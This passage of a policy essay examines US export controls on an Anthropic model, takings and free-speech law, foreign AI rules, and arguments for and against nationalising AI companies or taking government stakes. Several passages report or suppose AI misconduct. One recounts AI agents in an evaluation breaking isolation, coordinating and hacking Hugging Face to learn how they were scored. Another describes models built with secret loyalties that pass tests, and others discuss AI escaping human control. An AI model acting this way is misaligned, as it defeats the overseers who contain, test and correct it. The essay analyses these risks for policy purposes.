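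The government had therefore obtained more from one company than it asked of any company in the June order. OpenAI was also affected, limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". That description seems right for companies whose models are about as capable as Mythos, except that a licensing statute would normally set out what applicants must prove and how they can appeal.

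### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

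When someone abroad uses Fable, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release of the model's technology. Under existing rules, sharing source code, the human-readable form of a program, with a foreign national in the United States may be a deemed export. Sharing object code, the version that computers run, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. The government could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make sharing its answers one.

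The department's past practice also weakens its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied to Canadians and Britons too.

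Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of Fable's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. This theory would support controlling those particular answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

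Export law is much better suited to the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to the list of controlled technology, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A similar rule could stop a company from sending its weights to a foreign data centre, or require a licence before its foreign researchers could work with them, but it would not affect ordinary users.

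Companies have limited ways to fight an export order. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore make the same argument about the next model.

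### Could the government seize an AI company?

In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman could not do this without authority from Congress. Courts still follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he argued that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

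A president who seized an AI company by executive order would probably lose on the same ground. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order to supply the armed forces with articles or materials. Its drafters had factories and mines in mind, and a court might not accept that a model is an "article" or that a research company is a "plant".

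Congress could authorise a takeover. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a wartime statute. The government paid the owners according to their past earnings and returned the lines in 1920. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at market value, when the government takes private property for public use. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, about a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year. A court's award for the two shares that control Anthropic is harder to predict, because they carry no claim on profits.

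The Takings Clause lets the government seize private property but requires it to compensate the owner. The owner usually cannot block the seizure and has to sue for the money afterwards. Taking a copy of a model's weights might require compensation too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data the company submitted after a new law gave notice that the data could be disclosed. Congress could use the same approach for AI by making inspection a condition of releasing a model, as long as the condition was reasonably connected to safety.

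Regulation that leaves the owner in place rarely counts as a taking. Courts consider how much value the owner loses, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of restriction the government imposed. Anthropic would have struggled to win compensation for losing Fable for two and a half weeks, but it would have a better claim if the government permanently banned it from selling its best models.

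AI companies might also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as expression. Other courts have agreed but still upheld laws aimed at what a program does. Courts have not settled whether the same protection extends to a model's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A free speech claim would be most likely to succeed against an order to train a model to promote the government's opinions, and much less likely to succeed against a control on working exploit code.

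### Europe, the states and the United Kingdom

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

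The Commission can therefore take a model off the European market, much as the Commerce Department did with Fable, but it must follow published rules, and the EU courts can review its decision. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not protect against misuse by an army or intelligence service.

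California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Neither state licenses models. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

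The United Kingdom's main compulsory power concerns ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, any buyer, British or foreign, must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work. Ministers can block the deal, attach conditions or reverse it later. They can also intervene in sales of technology. Their first veto, in 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The act would let ministers stop a buyer who posed a security risk from taking over a British AI company, but if the company's existing owners decided to release a dangerous model to the public, ministers would need another law to prevent it.

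## Would public ownership make advanced AI less dangerous?

People who want to nationalise AI companies for safety usually argue that competition pushes companies to cut corners and that private security cannot keep a model's weights from hostile states. They conclude that the state should own AI development, because a single public project could protect the weights and slow down when a model looked dangerous. This conclusion also requires that the state could not get the same safety by regulating private companies, and that its own project would not create a worse danger.

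### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early version of the argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, by about 2030, and thought that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He found it absurd to leave such a weapon to a start-up. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a government-directed project, and that its core researchers would move to a secure site. This arrangement is closer to soft nationalisation than to a takeover. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the companies might keep their shareholders.

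Aschenbrenner thought regulation might be enough if AI improved slowly. But he expected AI to take over AI research, after which the situation would change every week. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements were ambiguous, while spies reported that China had stolen the weights and was racing ahead. He wanted a government chain of command to make such decisions, though he was "not confident that a government project would be competent".

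In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cited Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman complains that outsiders cannot see into the companies and so cannot tell whether these forecasts are sincere warnings or a way to attract investors. This is a good argument for compulsory inspection, but it supports public ownership only if inspectors couldn't find out the same things.

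Ackerman is less fair to a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, and victims could still sue.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders also mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with catastrophic results. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wants the government to use its half to block decisions that could harm Americans. If every share carries one vote, half the shares are enough to defeat an ordinary shareholder resolution. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so the government would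 also need board seats or a written veto.

### Does competition make companies careless?

The founders of OpenAI and later Anthropic feared that other companies would develop AI recklessly, and presented their own as the ones to trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that market incentives then co-opted both companies. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed that the US government take over the companies if investors lost faith in them, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

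Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work.) The clause is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful competitor. But it made the company's promise to maintain safeguards least reliable when competition was strongest.

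In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

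The attack is strong evidence that a leading AI company could not contain its own models, but much weaker evidence for public ownership. A government project would probably have hired many of the same engineers to test similar models, and there is no particular reason to expect it to isolate them better. Whoever owns the company, a law could require outside inspectors to check the isolation before such a test starts.

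Competition can also make companies more careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, points out that competitors have reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research so that they seem responsible. For example, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable, although Amazon invests in Anthropic as well as competing with it. Companies may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Competition probably helps most with faults that customers notice. A business soon learns that its chatbot invents invoices, but it can't easily find out whether the same model would help somebody make a pathogen.

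### What happened when nuclear plants changed owners

American nuclear power offers a better test of whether a stronger profit motive makes a dangerous technology less safe. Until the late 1990s, utilities ran most of the country's reactors, and state commissions set the utilities' prices to cover their costs and a fair return. Then many states deregulated electricity generation, and utilities transferred about half of the reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would ignore it.

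Her difference-in-differences method compares changes at the transferred reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that stayed with their utilities. This controls for national trends and lasting differences between plants. The results would still be misleading if utilities had sold reactors because of the reactors' safety records. Hausman found no significant difference between the two groups' records before the sales, and she argues that the transfers mostly followed from state electricity laws.

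The 2013 version of the study, in Hausman's thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors and five measures from the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She chose measures of things that operators would find hard to hide. After a transfer, unplanned power changes fell by an estimated 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' total radiation exposure fell by 25%, and their average exposure by 18%. These estimates are imprecise because accidents are rare, and some risks could have increased slightly. The transferred reactors also ran more of the time, so there was more opportunity for something to go wrong. For a given level of output, unplanned power changes fell by 28% and enforcement actions by 42%, and both results were statistically significant.

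Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so a company selling at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever the reactor shuts down. Good maintenance prevents many of the faults that cause both shutdowns and accidents. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, so it had less reason to avoid an outage.

Most of the sellers were investor-owned utilities, so the study does not compare public with private ownership. Hausman wrote in a 2014 summary for an LSE blog that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that her explanation relies on a strong regulator able to close unsafe plants. She also warned that the result might not hold for a plant facing closure, because its owner would have no future profits to protect and could skip repairs.

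These conditions matter a great deal for AI. A nuclear plant stops earning money when it breaks down, but a model that could help an attacker can keep earning money from its other users. No regulator in the United States has clear legal power to shut down such a model, as the argument over Fable showed. An AI company running out of money also has some of the same incentives as the owner of a plant about to close. Hausman's results therefore count against the idea that profit always undermines safety, but they don't support leaving AI companies unregulated.

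### Could the state keep the weights secret?

Aschenbrenner thought security alone was almost enough to justify a government project. He argued that if China could steal the weights, an American company's caution would matter little, because everyone would depend on China's caution instead. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favours securing frontier AI research, all the leading American developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Outsiders cannot easily check this because most evidence of espionage is secret.

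The companies' defences were weak when Belfield (2024) reviewed them in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield reported that no company met the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the highest levels are meant to stop a capable state. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help.

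A government can help AI companies with security without owning them. Defence contractors remain private while the government vets their staff, warns them about spies and sets rules for their buildings. Officials could do the same for several AI companies, and make strong security a condition of training the largest models.

Forethought's researchers could not decide whether model weights would be safer from theft in a single AI project than in several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be an obvious target, so China might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project would employ many people who could leak information. The researchers thought centralisation was more likely to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

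The American government has a mixed record of protecting dangerous technology. During the Second World War, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Leakers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017, and attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A state AI project would have better counter-intelligence than any company can afford. But its model would still be a file that one employee could copy, and the project could do nothing about the models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download.

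### Would a state project slow down?

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper contains the most detailed of these plans for making a government project cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, and addresses only how to reduce the risks if it does. At fixed points, such as before training begins or before staff start using a new model, the technical team would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. A civilian board of technical experts would decide by supermajority whether to continue, and Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.

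Any member of the technical staff who saw signs of extreme danger could have a training run halted, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel anonymously, through a representative. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a channel for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She expects the project would need to pause, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

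She thinks the government's advantage is that it could set one threshold for pausing, so that no company could get ahead by being less careful. Congress could achieve much the same with a law that applies one threshold to every company in the country. That law would not bind foreign competitors, but a state project would face them too.

The Fable case counts against the answer Aschenbrenner would give, that law is too slow. Anthropic switched off both models within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. The government had difficulty because it had no agreed standard of danger and no settled procedure, and buying Anthropic would not have given it either.

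Governments also rush projects, even though they have no shareholders to satisfy. In January 1986, NASA had a launch schedule to keep when engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died the next day.

A government AI project founded to beat China would be under much greater pressure. According to Forethought, pooling America's chips might lengthen the country's lead and give it more time to pause later. But China might respond by centralising too, stealing more or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. American leaders who had promised to win a race would also find it politically harder to stop. Forethought could not say whether the race would become faster or slower overall.

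Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to escape human control unless governments halt its development. They rate the risk of losing control as high both for a US national project and for private development with light regulation. They think a national project would lower the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists from high to low, but raise the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are judgements, but people this worried about AI would have good reason to recommend a government takeover if they thought it would help.

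Secrecy would make a state project's mistakes harder to discover. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington in a military experiment, and people living nearby did not learn of it until 1986. Even Aschenbrenner warns against copying the Manhattan Project too closely, since the vice president and most of Congress did not know it existed. He suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials.

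The project might also struggle to recruit. Aschenbrenner expects its researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who cannot normally get an American security clearance. Some of those who refused or failed the vetting would continue their work abroad. If the project lost many of its best safety researchers, it would be worse at recognising when to slow down.

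### Would an allied project be safer?

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI with democratic allies and private companies. Allied governments would share the cost of computing power and contribute things the United States needs, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce the most advanced chips. Supplying these would give the allies some influence over the project. He compares it with the F-35 fighter, which several countries paid for and an American company built. The F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

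He ranks three arrangements on seven criteria, with 1 the best.

| Criterion | Meaning | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot take the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It deploys models only after rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
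| Peaceful | It does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its operators are unlikely to abuse it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks in the private and national columns both add up to 16. Belfield doesn't add them, and ranks don't show how large the gaps are, but they offer little support for national ownership. The state does better on safety and security, and worse on racing, conflict and abuse of power. The allied project comes first on five criteria and last on feasibility. Its advantage on misuse depends on allies being willing to refuse a government that many of them rely on for their defence. Forethought also studied joint projects between governments, but when it published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), it had no plans to continue most of that work.

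### Could a government use its AI to seize power?

A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace both groups with AI systems that obey no one else. Developers could build secret loyalties into a model, so that it passes its tests but later serves a few people. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them for weapons, hacking and strategy to overpower everyone else.

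All of this could happen at a private company, but Forethought's note on centralisation gives several reasons to think a single state project would make it easier. No other American developer would have similar models, and fewer independent experts would be able to spot a secret loyalty. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the AI available to the public would be less advanced. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Its founders could write rules to limit its power, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was strong enough.

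The note tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good. This depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, which the note puts below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a centralised project that could stop development. That makes sense only if the project would in fact stop, and Barnett and Scher, who are far more worried about losing control, do not expect it to.

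Aschenbrenner thinks private control of advanced AI is more dangerous than public control. He thinks the head of an AI company could gain the power to overthrow the US government. He also thinks that constitutional checks on armed force have lasted for centuries, while an AI company's special governance collapsed the first time it was tested. He presumably means OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman. His fear of private power is reasonable, since citizens cannot vote out Elon Musk or Anthropic's founders.

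Aschenbrenner relies on generals refusing illegal orders as one check on the government's power. An army that had replaced many of its people with AI would lose part of that protection. The Constitution would still divide power among the president, Congress and the courts, but judges and legislators have always needed other people to carry out their decisions. Public ownership alone would therefore not give the public the kind of control Aschenbrenner has in mind.

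Some socialists also doubt that public ownership would make advanced AI less dangerous. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership, and says that workers whose jobs are at risk may be AI's largest stakeholders. Nationalisation could give a minister the powers of a chief executive without giving ordinary people any more influence.

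### Speech and surveillance

A government could also abuse an AI company without attempting a coup. When Sanders announced his bill, David Sacks warned of a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. According to Ma, he compared the result to Chinese social credit. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free speech organisation, has said that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Adam Thierer quotes both men in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, where he also raises concerns about innovation and cronyism. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* warns that even partial stakes could give future governments influence over tools people use to speak and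 find information.

American law gives this objection some support. A private AI company can invoke the First Amendment if officials order it to train a model to praise them. A state-owned company would be in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court generally lets the government choose which views it expresses, and a court might treat the model's answers as government speech. However, public ownership would give users some protection. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court held that Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment because the government had created it for public purposes and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. A nationalised AI company, unlike a private one, probably could not ban customers for their political opinions.

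Public ownership could also make surveillance easier. Police who want to read someone's chatbot conversations usually have to serve the company with a warrant or another legal demand, which the company can contest. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would still apply to a state-owned company, but its managers would have less reason to resist a request from another part of the government that appointed them. The person whose conversations were read might never find out.

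The objection also applies to regulation. Thierer's own examples include Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened the licences of broadcasters the government did not own over their coverage of a war and jokes about the president. Soon after warning about government control of AI, Sacks blamed Anthropic for refusing to withdraw Fable. Officials with the power to license models could press companies to change their models' answers about politics, so a licensing law would need to limit regulators to named dangers such as help with biological weapons.

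Public ownership does not always bring political control. The BBC is publicly owned, and its journalists regularly embarrass ministers. Its charter protects their independence, though the government still sets the licence fee and has a large say in choosing the chair.

### Which checks would answer both fears?

A useful check has to restrain both a reckless company and a government that wants to abuse its power. Having several independent developers helps, because neither a chief executive nor a president then controls the only advanced models. The developers would still need a common minimum standard, or the others would have to keep up with the least careful one. Forethought suggests letting a central body approve the training of significantly more capable models while several companies continue to build them. In another version, a single project would do only the initial training and safety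 tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them.

The approving body should not run the project or answer only to the president. Congress learned this from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board comes closer, since Congress would give it binding authority. Its members would need fixed terms and a budget the president could not cut off, and courts would need the power to review their decisions. Current American law might not protect the members from dismissal, because the Supreme Court has been widening the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies.

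A technical check could help when the legal ones fail. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every authorised party had approved it with a cryptographic key. If a company, a regulator and an allied government each held a key, none could secretly train a frontier model on those chips. Engineers would first have to build this feature into chips without making them slow or insecure. The check also controls only training, so it would not stop someone from misusing a finished model.

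Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outside experts audit finished models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Staff at companies and agencies would also need legal protection if they reported illegal orders. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

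Some of these measures conflict. Sharing near-frontier models with several companies makes it harder for one owner to dominate the others, but gives spies more copies to steal. Requiring several approvals before training prevents a president or chief executive from acting alone, but lets any one party delay a model that the others urgently need for defence.

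## Would public ownership share the gains without slowing progress?

Some supporters of public ownership care more about sharing AI's profits than about safety. If AI makes a few companies very profitable while people lose their jobs, publicly owned shares would give everyone part of the profits. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state fund that invests for the long term (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

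But AI companies sell shares to pay for chips and give shares to researchers as part of their pay, so a government that takes too many could slow down the work that makes the shares valuable.

### What the Sanders bill requires

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is low for a bill that Sanders says is aimed at the largest AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May. A maker of warehouse robots with no frontier model could also owe the bill's tax.

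A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business. Alphabet would have to split its models, chips and data centres from Google's search engine, which increasingly relies on them, and SpaceX would have to part with xAI. The bill would also bar any company in another line of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic.

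Each AI business would then pay the tax in newly issued shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If it issues 50 more to the government, the government owns 50 of 150, or a third. To give the government half, the company has to issue 100. The senator's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a tax of "50 percent of their equity", which could mean either 50 or 100 new shares. The bill requires the government to hold 50% of all shares after the company has paid, so the company must issue 100. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The penalty for underpaying replaces the 50% with 60%, which would take 150 new shares.

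The tax would continue for as long as the company issued shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Whenever the company sold shares to investors or gave them to employees, it would have to give the government the same number. If a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the government, raised $20 billion by selling shares, it would then be worth $220 billion, and the government's half would be worth $110 billion. The new investors would insist on $20 billion of shares for their $20 billion, which would leave $90 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $100 billion before. Half of the money raised would in effect have gone from them to the government. Companies could borrow instead, but lenders are wary of businesses that lose money. For an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars at a time, this may be the most damaging part of the bill.

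Calling the transfer a tax could matter in court, because the government owes no compensation for collecting taxes. Judges would have to decide whether a demand for half of a company's votes counts as a tax.

### Who would cast the votes?

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members, subject to the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the speaker of the House (three). One seat would be for labour, another for public safety or national security, and others for people with experience of AI, privacy or managing large funds. No more than four members could belong to the same party. But a party that held the White House and both chambers, as the Republicans did when Sanders introduced the bill, would write every list and choose the nominees.

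The commissioners would have more protection from conflicts of interest than the officials who now negotiate government stakes. They could not own shares in AI companies or work for such a company within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, if the courts upheld that limit.

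Sanders's bill would give the government half of each class of shares, including the special shares that founders use to keep control. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the vote would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. The government could not pass a resolution with only half the votes, but it would usually get its way, because the commission would vote the government's shares as a bloc while the other half would be split among many shareholders who rarely all agree. This makes the bill closer to nationalisation than Sanders implies when he talks about blocking harmful decisions.

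In the op-ed that previewed the bill, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board. The final text requires the commission to elect as many directors as its votes allow. Those directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and those shareholders could not sue them for it.

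### Where would the money come from?

Senator Sanders's office estimates in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that an annual payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of the country's about 340 million people. But those payments would leave nothing from the annual payout for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

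The $7 trillion also depends on the bill covering many companies. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. A 50% stake in each company would be worth about $0.9 trillion in total, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other businesses. The table shows what different stakes would pay at those valuations, assuming a 5% payout.

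| Stake | Value | Annual payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $909 billion | $45 billion | $134 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $91 billion | $4.5 billion | $13 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

Sanders told reporters that the cash for these payments would come from the companies' dividends, and he acknowledged that many of the companies do not make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the government, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their total value, for the fund to collect $350 billion. Large American companies typically pay out little more than 1% of their value a year.

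Chipmakers could afford to pay some dividends, but Lichtenberg cites a projected loss of $14 billion at OpenAI for 2026 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion at xAI for 2025. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. The commission could use its votes to demand dividends anyway, but the money would come out of the budgets for chips and research.

The bill says that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, so the fund could not rely on selling them to pay its dividend. Roll Call reported that the bill would not allow the fund to raise cash by selling shares, but the wording is narrower than that, and the commission might still be able to sell for another reason, such as getting out of a failing company. The fund would have to wait until the companies are mature enough to pay dividends of their own, and Americans who lose their jobs to AI in the meantime would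 get little from it.

The press release says that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payout follows the fund's average market value, so if prices halved, so would the payments. The annual payment from Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, even though that fund holds many kinds of investment.

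Norway's fund, which Sanders also cites, works very differently from the one he proposes. It invests only abroad, holds small stakes in thousands of companies, and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. These rules limit its losses and its political influence. Sanders would have the American government put its whole fund into one domestic industry and take half of the votes.

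### Smaller stakes and ordinary taxes

Sanders's bill lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of an AI wealth fund, and both have proposed one, but neither has offered half of its shares. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It later discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. At the valuations in the table, 5% of OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year.

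An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The timing supports that suspicion, since the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its best models. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it delayed a profitable release. Even a stake without votes would create this conflict, though a 5% stake would be small next to the government's other interests. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

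Trump likes the idea of public stakes but has left the details open. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate the shares in the version he discussed with OpenAI, and that industry sources guessed at 1% to 5%. His officials disagree about where the shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children (Fortune, 2026).

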